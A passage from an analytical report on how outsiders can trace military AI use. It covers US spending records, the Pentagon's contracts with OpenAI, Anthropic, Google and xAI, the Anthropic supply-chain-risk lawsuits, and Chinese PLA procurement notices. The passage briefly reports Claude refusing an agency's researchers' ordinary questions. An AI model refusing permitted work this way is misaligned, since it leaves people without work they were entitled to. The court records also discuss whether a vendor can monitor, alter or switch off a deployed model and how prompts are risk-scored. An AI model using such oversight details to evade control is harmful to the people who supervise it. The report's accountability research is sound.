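| Obligated, in HigherGov's copies | About $2.0 million | $3.5 million |
| Current end date | 15 June 2027 | 15 October 2026 |
| First public report | The same day | About five months later |

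The Chief Digital and AI Office's agreement has a ceiling 57 times as high as Cyber Command's, but Cyber Command's agreement has 75% more money committed to it.

Poulson partly attributes the silence to the rules on publishing OTAs, and the government did make its database harder to search in February 2026, but these explain only some of the delay. With the usual 90-day wait, the entry would have become public around 14 January. HigherGov's copy lists the one-year agreement as 25% complete, which also dates that copy to January or the first half of February. The official wait therefore accounts for about three months, after which the entry was probably public for several weeks before the search page closed. A search for OpenAI's name should have found it during those weeks. Probably nobody was looking, because the award was too small for the daily announcements and neither the company nor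 the command advertised it.

The delay mattered because people were arguing about this relationship in the meantime. On 2 March OpenAI published the department's assurance that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would not use its services. Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency, so the agreement does not contradict the assurance on its face. But the NSA's director has traditionally led both organizations, and readers of OpenAI's statement would have wanted to know that the company already had Cyber Command as a customer.

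### Where $62.9 billion in flexible agreements went

OpenAI's two agreements are tiny compared with the department's total obligations through prototype and production OTAs, which GAO found grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024. These obligations totaled $62.9 billion from 2021 to 2024, and 90% of that was for prototypes. GAO did not determine how much of the money was for AI.

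The largest recipient on paper is Advanced Technology International, with $15.5 billion, about a quarter of the total. It manages consortia, which are groups of companies, universities and non-profits that sign up to bid for work in a particular field. The government makes an agreement with the consortium, and the manager passes most of the funds on to the members that do the work. Four such managers are among the ten largest recipients in GAO's list, and together they account for $24.5 billion, or 39% of all OTA money.

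A start-up that supplied a language model through a consortium could therefore be listed in the database under the consortium manager's name. GSA added fields for the actual supplier in June 2022, and GAO checked how officials had filled them in for fiscal 2023 and 2024. Officials had named the right company in 2,036 of 2,431 entries (84%) and had listed the consortium manager as the supplier in the other 395. These figures count entries and don't measure how much money is still recorded under the wrong company.

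Part of the problem is a flaw in the database's design. Some consortia operate under a single master agreement, and officials add each new project as a change to it. FPDS copies the original entry's details into every later change, and officials cannot replace them with the new supplier's name. Contracting officials have the names in their own files, and the department could fix this flaw without declassifying anything.

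A more serious gap for anyone tracking adoption is that the department does not systematically record which standard contracts grew out of prototypes. If a trial goes well, the department can buy the product at scale through either a production OTA or a standard contract, and that purchase would be useful evidence that the tool had moved from experiment towards routine use. For standard contracts, the department asks officials to report by hand each year which ones followed prototypes. Of the 48 it listed for fiscal 2023, GAO found that only seven had done so. Officials blamed a field that they had accidentally left out of the form.

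### Who can search the records, and whether to trust them

For years anyone could search FPDS anonymously. Poulson (2025) reported in *The U.S. Government silently disabled anonymous public access to billions of dollars* that this access disappeared in January 2025. Two help-desk workers told him that the change was deliberate. Access returned on 28 January without an explanation from GSA.

The lasting change came a year later, when the public search page on FPDS.gov closed on February 24, 2026. Users now need an account on SAM.gov, the government's site for companies that do business with it. GSA's *FPDS.gov Decommissions on February 24, 2026* (2026) confirms what Poulson wrote about both changes. Anyone can open an account, so the requirement is more an inconvenience than a barrier, but people must now identify themselves to the government before they look up what it buys.

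GSA told people who did not want an account that the data would still be available on USAspending. This was true for ordinary contracts but bad advice for anyone looking for OTAs, because agencies did not have to report them to USAspending. FPDS had been the main public source for OTAs.

Poulson also describes new limits on how much data software can download from SAM.gov. GSA confirms that it is replacing the old data feed with one that requires a key, but the only evidence given here for the limits is his account. In August 2026, GSA's *Contract Awards Data and Searching Now in SAM.gov* (2026) still listed the old feed as due to close "later in FY 2026".

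Congress has since tried to close the OTA gap. The president signed the Stop Secret Spending Act on 11 September 2026, according to *President signs four bills on spending transparency, disaster taxes and memorials* (2026), a local news report. The version the House passed in July, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives the Treasury three years to bring OTA data into USAspending automatically. If that version became law, the deadline is September 2029. If the work takes longer than a year, the Treasury must meanwhile publish a list of the previous fiscal year's OTAs, with detailed descriptions. It must also report annually how much award spending is missing from the site and why, including whether the reason is classification. These reports could provide an official figure for the hidden spending, though the text does not clearly require a separate amount for each reason.

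According to a press release from the Office of Rep. Goodlander, *Goodlander backed bipartisan bill to crack down on corruption*, GAO found $77.5 billion of Defense Department spending between 2021 and 2025 that never appeared on USAspending. This is broadly in line with GAO's figure of $62.9 billion for the first four of those years.

The official databases may also contain false entries. A security researcher, Ronald Lovelace, told Poulson that he had inserted two fake subawards to OpenAI, of $1 each, to show that it was possible. (A subaward is money that a main contractor or grant recipient passes on to another organisation.) Lovelace says he reported the flaw to GSA's inspector general in mid-2025, and Poulson found both entries still there in March 2026. The inspector general's office did not answer Poulson's questions. The Department of Energy has publicly thanked Lovelace for finding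 real flaws elsewhere, which makes his account more believable, but no official source has confirmed it.

Poulson had found something similar several years earlier, when USAspending listed a $1 billion subaward from Palantir to itself, with a description that named a homeless shelter. The person who had made the entry admitted to him by phone that they had done so, and the entry later disappeared.

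GAO's work on data quality looked for ordinary mistakes, so it neither confirms nor rules out tampering. In *Federal Spending Transparency*, GAO found that only 36 of 70 agencies could show they had completed the yearly check of their purchasing data, though those 36 accounted for more than 99% of the money. Of five large buyers that GAO studied closely, one had not designed a statistically valid sample for the check and three had no adequate plan for correcting errors. The law requiring inspectors general to review spending data lapsed in 2021, and the new Act brings the reviews back.

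For frontier AI, it is sensible to treat subaward data as a lead to follow up. Two fake $1 entries would inflate a count of OpenAI's government customers, even though they add almost nothing to a sum of its revenue.

### Purchases under another company's name

Even error-free spending data would miss much of the Pentagon's frontier AI, because the department often buys models from companies that did not make them.

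Maven, the Palantir software that brought Claude into classified settings, is the clearest case. A database entry for Maven does not list the models inside it. Subaward data might name a model's maker if Palantir reported the arrangement, but USAspending covers only the tier directly below the main contractor, so a model that reached Palantir through another supplier could be missing from the data. The House text of the Stop Secret Spending Act lists "a subaward below a primary subaward" as one reason spending may be missing from the site.

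Cloud contracts create the same difficulty. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models and Amazon sells access to Anthropic's, and both have large Pentagon cloud contracts. A unit that turned on a model inside its existing cloud account might add to a bill that already covered storage and computing power. The database would show money going to Microsoft or Amazon, as before. Counting the whole bill as AI spending would badly overstate the amount, because much cloud spending has nothing to do with AI. Maven, for example, processed drone footage for years before it included a language model.

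Some of the most widely available tools cost almost nothing. In August 2025, under deals that GSA arranged, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of their chatbots for $1, and Google offered a version of Gemini for 47 cents per agency. A $1 order is far below the micro-purchase threshold, so officials need not enter it in the database. Even if they did, spending during the offer would suggest almost no adoption, though the product could be among the most used. Vendors have good reasons to make such offers, since staff who get used to a product may want to keep it at full price. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes cases in which companies brought AI to agencies that had not set out any need for it.

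FPDS excludes classified purchases. The way GAO chose AI purchases to examine gives an idea of the difference this makes. Its auditors could start with public inventories and news reports for civilian agencies, but for the Pentagon they worked with officials, using a classified list of over 200 AI-related activities.

The intelligence agencies' budgets are even less public. The government publishes one annual total for national intelligence, $76.5 billion in fiscal 2024, and another for military intelligence, $29.8 billion that year. An agency could double its spending on language models without visibly changing either number. Poulson reports that Anthropic has worked with the CIA since at least late 2023, but the totals can't be used to check that.

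### What the money can establish

An obligation is strong evidence of a purchase, better than a press release, because the government has committed money to a named seller on a known date. For Cyber Command, an obligation was the only public evidence for months, and the purchase would not have appeared in any AI inventory. A contract ceiling is closer to a statement of intent. A missing entry is very weak evidence that nothing was bought, because many purchases go through resellers, cost too little to report or are secret.

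Access is also hard to infer from payments. OpenAI's agreement with the Chief Digital and AI Office began more than 14 months before ChatGPT appeared on GenAI.mil, and the portal may not depend on that agreement. Staff could have been testing the company's models elsewhere throughout that period, or hardly at all.

The best clue to routine use would be spending that rises with activity. If a supplier charged for each request, growing obligations would suggest growing use, whereas a flat fee would stay the same however many people logged in. Neither kind of payment would show whether a headquarters had come to rely on the model or how it affected anyone's decisions.

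Renewals are a little more informative because they suggest that someone thought the product worth keeping, although offices also renew subscriptions out of habit. Cyber Command's agreement runs until 15 October 2026, and because of the 90-day delay, an extension signed that day would not normally become public until mid-January 2027. If the command switched to a classified contract or bought the same model through a cloud provider, the public records would stop, as they would if the staff had given up on ChatGPT after a year.

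## What contract texts, company statements and court filings show

An outsider has to read the contract to learn what the military may do with a model, and what the model's maker can still see and change once it is running, because spending records don't include this information. Until 2026, outsiders mostly had press releases. Then a news site sued the government to obtain the contracts, and Anthropic sued the Pentagon for banning its products.

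### What four companies agreed to do

In September 2026, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reported on more than 400 pages of contract papers, which the outlet got through a lawsuit under the US Freedom of Information Act. The papers cover the agreements that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI made with the Pentagon in mid-2025, and later amendments. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and military intelligence to "warfighting".

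The contract texts show that these deals are closer to partnerships than to the software sales the 2025 announcements suggested. All four contracts have an "information sharing" provision that covers both sides. The companies give the Pentagon access to their best models, brief it on how those models perform and comment on its AI strategy. The Pentagon may give the companies test data for military uses, its plans for future AI adoption and "briefings on DoD operational missions and threats". Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on "responsible AI". Engineers and policy staff from all four companies are to join tabletop exercises, in which participants play through an imagined crisis.

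The contracts also schedule "risk forecasting" sessions, in which the companies predict the dangers of their next models so that the Pentagon can "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that letting companies report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. She would rather rely on independent assessments. Developers have reasons to play down some dangers and exaggerate others, but they know things about unreleased models that an independent assessor usually doesn't. A candid forecast would give the Pentagon an early warning that the public didn't receive. The contracts can't show how candid the forecasts were, or whether they went beyond the companies' published safety reports.

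OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 covers the use of its models on classified networks. It lets the company embed engineers with the military to help personnel set up and use the system. The engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or in a field such as cyberspace.

Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge, told The Intercept that engineers were "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The wording that The Intercept quotes supports the first part of her claim better than the second. It lists "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems" as areas in which the companies would refine their models, and an autonomous system could be an armed drone or a program that reorders spare parts.

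A contract is evidence of a purchase and perhaps of some stated intent, but not of what was done under it. For example, a clause that lets OpenAI send an engineer to a command doesn't show that one went.

### What the government blacked out

In later versions of the contracts, the Pentagon added to the list of things the companies must deliver. The government redacted the descriptions of these additions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

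The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment. The section may explain how OpenAI checks that the military stays within the company's limits, which OpenAI says it can do. Judging by the heading alone, it could equally cover the military's own supervision of the system.

The Intercept found no such section in the papers for Google and xAI, but those papers don't include the companies' contracts for classified networks, where any oversight terms would most likely appear. The government has so far handed over only OpenAI's contract for classified networks, and The Intercept is still waiting for the other companies' equivalents.

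Two of the released documents indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model refused military requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon both say that these were drafts, released in error, and that the final contract has no such provision. Both would prefer this to be true, and outsiders can't check it without the full final text. But even a discarded draft would be some evidence of what one side wanted. The request wouldn't be very surprising, since Anthropic advertised that its own government models "refuse less".

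The Intercept has been suing OpenAI since 2024 for training ChatGPT on its articles. This is a reason to be careful with the article's tone and choice of critics, but less of a reason to doubt its quotations from government papers.

### Public statements beside the private terms

The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov through other companies' platforms since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June, so even a product it wanted to publicise was in use for about three months before the public was told. Defence and intelligence agencies had used some form of Claude since 2024. In an April 2026 order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), appeals judges wrote that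 this early use was "in connection with various military operations".

The California ruling also describes the usage policy that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted by January 2026. It was looser than the public policy and permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations (attacks on computer networks). It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, so the words "autonomous systems" in Anthropic's 2025 contract can't simply mean that the company had agreed to build autonomous weapons.

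OpenAI's published limits look similar. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". The Intercept quotes no such clause from the pages it obtained, but the clause may be redacted.

Without the full wording of these limits, it is hard to tell how they fit with the Pentagon's own instructions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. OpenAI's limits may only repeat what the law already forbids, in which case they add no restrictions on the Pentagon. If they go further than the law, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI roughly what it was punishing Anthropic for demanding.

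The Pentagon used similar language in May 2026, when it announced that eight companies would supply its classified networks for "lawful operational use". What that phrase permits depends on existing law and on how government lawyers interpret it, so outsiders can rule out almost no specific use of the models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had objected to this approach, arguing that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". An agency might, for example, lawfully hold thousands of scattered records about someone and have a model assemble them into an account of that person's life.

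### How Anthropic and the Pentagon came to court

According to Judge Rita Lin's California ruling, the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal, and neither side contested this. In autumn 2025 they discussed putting Claude on the portal, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The Intercept instead traces the dispute to talks about classified networks. The talks evidently went beyond the portal, but the Pentagon was already using Claude Gov under the old restrictions, apparently without complaint, and had granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

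Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. Between December and early March, he exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Lin found these exchanges consistently respectful.

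Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, treating Anthropic as essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without restrictions. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The government's lawyers later conceded that this ban had no statutory basis.

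Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws that let him exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. One was a provision that Congress passed for 2011 out of concern that attackers could reach military networks through their suppliers. The other was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

Michael had set out the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. But on the morning of 4 March, after the designation had been signed, he emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the official notice the same day. Anthropic (2026) says in its appeal brief that it received the underlying determination on 19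 March, ten days after it sued.

Anthropic sued in two places because the 2018 Act requires challenges to be filed in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The company challenged the older provision in Lin's court in California.

### What a vendor can see, change or switch off

Much of the argument was about what an AI company can do once its model runs on a military network. The main evidence was a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Michael made two sworn declarations for the government. The table compares Ramasamy's account, as Lin relays it, with what Michael and the government's lawyers claimed.

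| Question | Anthropic's sworn account | The government's account |
|---|---|---|
| Can it read the military's prompts? | No | No evidence to the contrary |
| Can it monitor use in another way? | No. Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic has no access to them | No evidence to the contrary |
| Can it change a model that is already running? | No. The model is static, and an update means replacing it with a newly trained one | At first yes, through "backdoors". The government later backed away from this |
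| Can it switch the model off? | No | At first yes. The government later backed away from this too |
| Can it enforce its usage policy? | Only through the contract | The policy amounts to an "operational veto" |
| Can it build restrictions into the next model? | The Pentagon and cloud providers test every new model and approve it before use | Yes, secretly and in advance |

Lin concluded that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access". In court, "undisputed" means that the other side offered no real evidence against a claim, not that an independent engineer inspected the network. Ramasamy worked for Anthropic, which badly needed to show that it had no access.

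Even so, Ramasamy's testimony is some of the best evidence available on military AI. He gave it under oath, and his opponents controlled the systems he was describing. They said they were auditing Anthropic's existing technology for intrusions, and they would have had strong reason to tell the judge if they had found one. Instead, they used his description of the testing regime in their own argument. Outside court, Amodei told Bloomberg News that he didn't know whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an air strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, which is consistent with Ramasamy's testimony.

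Michael's declarations explain the "approval role" that he accused Anthropic of demanding. He said under oath that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. That is narrower than signing off on missions, which the phrase suggests. Lin treated it as an offer of flexibility, though a commander might reasonably object that nobody has time to make such a call during an attack. But Anthropic had no way to see or stop the use, so it would have depended on the Pentagon choosing to call.

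The risk scores could be relevant to measuring military use. If software on the closed network scores prompts, someone on that side probably has a log they could use to count the prompts.

His account covers only Claude Gov, and OpenAI describes a different arrangement. If OpenAI does run and update safety software around its models, it has more control over a deployed system than Anthropic ever had. The Pentagon reportedly agreed to this on 27 February, the day it began punishing Anthropic, and days later Michael cited the danger of a vendor interfering with its model during operations. Officials may have trusted OpenAI more, or the software may do less than OpenAI suggests, which was Amodei's view. In an internal memo that The Information published, he called the software "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival within hours of losing the Pentagon's business.

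Engineers embedded in a military headquarters could give OpenAI another view of how the military uses its models, but as cleared staff they could publish little of what they learned.

### Two rulings on one set of events

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. The older provision defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that openly insisting on contract terms did not meet this definition. She also held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and noted that it could choose another vendor.

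A week later Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported. The designation under the 2018 Act was still in force, though his post sounded like defiance of the court.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one. The 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. They accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but said the outcome depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*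 (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the Act required malicious intent.

The majority said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older provision, but the two courts gave similar evidence very different weight. The law firm Steptoe, in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), lists two incidents that persuaded the majority: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential military operation would breach its terms of use.

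Lin discussed what appear to be the same incidents. In her account, the researchers worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and used the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The objection to an operation was a comment that an unnamed executive made to a software vendor, and Amodei then assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. The courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Lin found that it was punishing public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit held that it was reacting to a refused contract term, according to Mondaq.

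In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. A headquarters that routinely relies on a model could be in trouble if the model refused a request at a bad moment, even if the supplier had no backdoor.

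Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every new model and decides whether to deploy it. Testing would surely catch a model that refused all targeting work, but it might well miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances, because nobody can try every prompt. Any company's model has this problem, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other "black box" AI. Anthropic differed mainly because it had said openly which uses it opposed.

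On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the panel or the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a weak basis for a forecast. In the meantime, Lin's injunction blocks one designation and the other remains in force.

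### Why lawsuits reveal more, and only occasionally

When someone requests documents under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency that holds them makes the initial decision about what to withhold. It can black out military secrets and a company's confidential business information. The Intercept had to sue, but a court in such a suit decides which pages the agency must release, and nobody has to explain or defend the deal.

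In Anthropic's case, both kinds of secrecy weakened. The company volunteered details of its product and usage policy because they helped its argument. The government had to justify its decision with the documents behind it, and it put that whole record on the public docket, including the emails between Amodei and Michael. Lin cites pages of the record numbered above 1,500. In Washington, Anthropic filed a 422-page appendix on 22 April, 44 days after suing, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Intercept obtained a similar number of pages, many heavily redacted, and reported on them more than a year after the original agreements.

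The litigation also exposed facts that neither side was particularly trying to publicise, including messages that officials sent as they hurried to drop Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, told teams to pause work it funded that used Anthropic's AI. A State Department official wrote of the need to "strip them out as a sub", meaning a subcontractor. Spending databases record subcontracting relationships badly.

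While explaining how narrow the designation was, the government's lawyers also acknowledged that a contractor could still use Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system, according to the legal briefing *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. This applied only to the older provision, and the Pentagon could still forbid the practice in other ways. But it means that removing Claude from a network would not show that the software there was built without it.

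This information became public because a negotiation failed. If Amodei had accepted the draft that Michael thought was very close to agreement on 4 March, outsiders would probably know nothing about Claude Gov's risk scores. Companies that reached agreement, such as Google and xAI, have given no comparable testimony about what they can see.

Lawyers also file only what bears on the dispute. Nobody needed to establish how many people used Claude, how often or for what, so the ruling contains little about routine use and less about its effects. It doesn't identify the operation that the Anthropic executive asked about. Anthropic told the court that the full ban could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, but this estimate includes defence contractors' civilian business, so it doesn't measure military spending on Claude.

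The government's treatment of Anthropic may also discourage other companies from going to court, or from discussing their terms at all. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar action, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that it would chill professional debate. If suppliers settle their disagreements privately, the contracts that The Intercept is still waiting for may be the best chance of learning what Google and xAI agreed to, depending on how much the government redacts.

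## What Chinese military procurement notices show

When a unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, wants an AI system, it may publish a notice stating which model the system should use, which chips it should run on and how many months the supplier has to finish it. By comparison, the public record of US Cyber Command's agreement with OpenAI describes the purchase in three words. Researchers have collected thousands of the PLA's notices, which are probably the best public evidence of what it wants from AI, though they are much weaker evidence of which systems it has.

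### How a notice becomes data

The PLA posts notices on an online procurement platform at several stages of a purchase. A unit may disclose that it intends to buy something, then publish a tender or ask for quotations. Once it has chosen a supplier, it can post an award notice listing the winner, up to three of the bidders and often the price.

Most of the systematic work on these notices comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. The researchers searched a much larger collection of notices for possible AI purchases, using a long list of Chinese keywords that ranged from "neural network" to "swarm". They then classified each candidate twice, once by comparing its project title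 with further lists of AI and non-AI terms, and once by using GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to apply the study's definition of AI. If the two results differed, a person decided. The model also extracted the winners, bidders and prices, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

This is a sensible way to review many documents, but people checked mainly the cases where the two methods disagreed, so an error that both made could easily go unnoticed. The definition of AI is also very broad, so a language model and a drone simulator each count as one AI purchase. It covers data collection and hardware that *may* use AI, and the title keywords include words as general as "data" and "experiment".

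Translation adds some uncertainty. For CSET's second study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) used the same OpenAI model to translate the notices and consulted the Chinese text of those they analysed. They warn that the Chinese word for "target" can mean something to shoot at or an object a sensor is tracking. In the notices about space, they often couldn't tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital mechanics, and they included the doubtful cases.

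### Who wins the contracts

McFaul and colleagues' final dataset contained 2,857 award notices. Of the 3,789 organisations that bid, 1,560 won at least one contract and 338 won two or more. After crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations, the researchers looked up each of those 338 and divided them into state-owned firms, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", which are companies that report no state ownership.

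| Type of winner (two or more awards) | Awards | Total of published prices | Average published price |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned firms | About 410 (implied by the other figures) | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

As a group, the newer private companies won the most contracts, though the old state defence groups won the most money. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state network of research institutes, won 92 awards, and China Electronics Technology Group, a state conglomerate that makes radars and command systems, won 90. Among the newer private companies, only iFlytek Digital won 20 or more.

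iFlytek Digital also shows how loose the "nontraditional" category is. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company with links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, until 2021. iFlytek then reportedly sold its shares to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives. The study counts the firm as nontraditional because it doesn't describe itself as state-owned, and the researchers accept that many such firms almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state. The finding that 243 of the 338 repeat winners were nontraditional is therefore good evidence that the PLA buys from many suppliers outside the old defence groups, and poor evidence of how independent those suppliers are. It also leaves out the 1,222 organisations that won a single contract, which together account for over 40% of the awards.

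The 2,090 notices with prices add up to $535.5 million over two years, or about $256,000 each. China's military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year, so these notices very likely cover a small part of the PLA's AI spending. A much less likely explanation is that the PLA spends very little on AI.

McFaul and colleagues conclude that the PLA significantly expanded its AI purchasing over the period. They counted 1,039 awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about 20%, although their report gives 16%. Notices from early 2023 are missing, and part of the increase could be due to units publishing more of their awards rather than buying more.

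### What the PLA asks for

Probasco and colleagues studied requests rather than awards. They had more than 9,000 from the same two years and concentrated on those for command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. They did not count requests by type because many were vague or covered several tasks, so their report is a better guide to the range of the PLA's interests than to the proportions.

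Many requests were for decision support, meaning software that gathers information and suggests courses of action to commanders. One unit wanted to predict how certain kinds of political events would develop. Another wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many requests were also for help finding ships and submarines. The United States has an advantage in this task, which the PLA would need to overcome in a war over Taiwan.

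Some requests concern subjects that armed forces rarely discuss in public. One was for a deepfake system that could swap faces in a video and had a searchable library of video, audio and text in at least ten languages. Another was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. A third was for a language model to collect "cognitive domain information" from across the internet, apparently to work out how best to influence particular people.

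Other requests were closer to office security. One base wanted over 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses. Several units wanted software to catch people gambling online or using tools that get around China's internet controls. Those people may well have been the PLA's own soldiers.

Most budgets were small, and deadlines were often three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this to mean that the PLA is trying many things and doesn't expect all of them to work. They found no requests for major weapons systems. Their report largely leaves out drones and robots, but they covered those in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, summarised in The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

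### Notices that name DeepSeek

Relatively few of these notices specify a model. Those that do often name DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download and run. CSET's collection of requests, which stops at the end of 2024, already includes some for DeepSeek's models.

*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, found dozens of notices over six months for tools based on DeepSeek. The procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, or more than four million in six months, so even a hundred DeepSeek notices would be about one in 45,000. Such notices are rare, but their share of the total is a poor measure of their importance because the total presumably includes notices for food, uniforms and building repairs.

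Private firms won most of these contracts. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which sells servers that run on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek does not need to be a party to such a deal, because a contractor can download its model and build the tool. A search for DeepSeek among the winners could therefore miss the use of its models, much as a search for contracts with Anthropic would have missed Claude inside Maven. A unit with its own servers and programmers might not need a contract. American officials have a similar problem at home. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, found that Chinese downloadable models were already common in the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

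Reuters saw the Jamestown report before publication. In a story carried by the Taipei Times, it said it could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen. Reuters had seen a dozen from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek, and one that named Alibaba's rival model, Qwen. Twelve tenders are enough to establish that PLA units were asking for DeepSeek, but they don't confirm Jamestown's claim that such notices became more frequent during the year.

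In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), CSET's McFaul and Bresnick previewed a study of how the PLA buys language models. They had found requests for models made by DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others. In August 2025, for example, one unit requested a DeepSeek system for translation, document drafting, flight path analysis and image comparison. Others wanted DeepSeek to help control groups of unmanned vehicles or to work with propaganda systems. The preview gives examples but no count of notices for each model. The full study was not on CSET's *Reports* page in early October 2026, but it may have been published earlier, since the page showed mostly September publications.

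The two House committees published their report in November 2026. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), they found an October 2024 notice that called for models from Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, on a military office network. A notice dated 10 July specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network where staff practise attacks and defence, and listed "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" among the functions. McFaul and Bresnick quote the same two phrases from a cyber range notice that a unit in Anhui province published in March 2025. The two notices may concern one project, or two units may have copied the same specification. If they concern one project, adding up the notices in different reports would count it twice.

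The committees also reported, with "moderate confidence", a channel between Zhipu and a PLA cyber intelligence unit, based on visits to the company's headquarters by people associated with the unit. The committees didn't identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

### Patents and research papers

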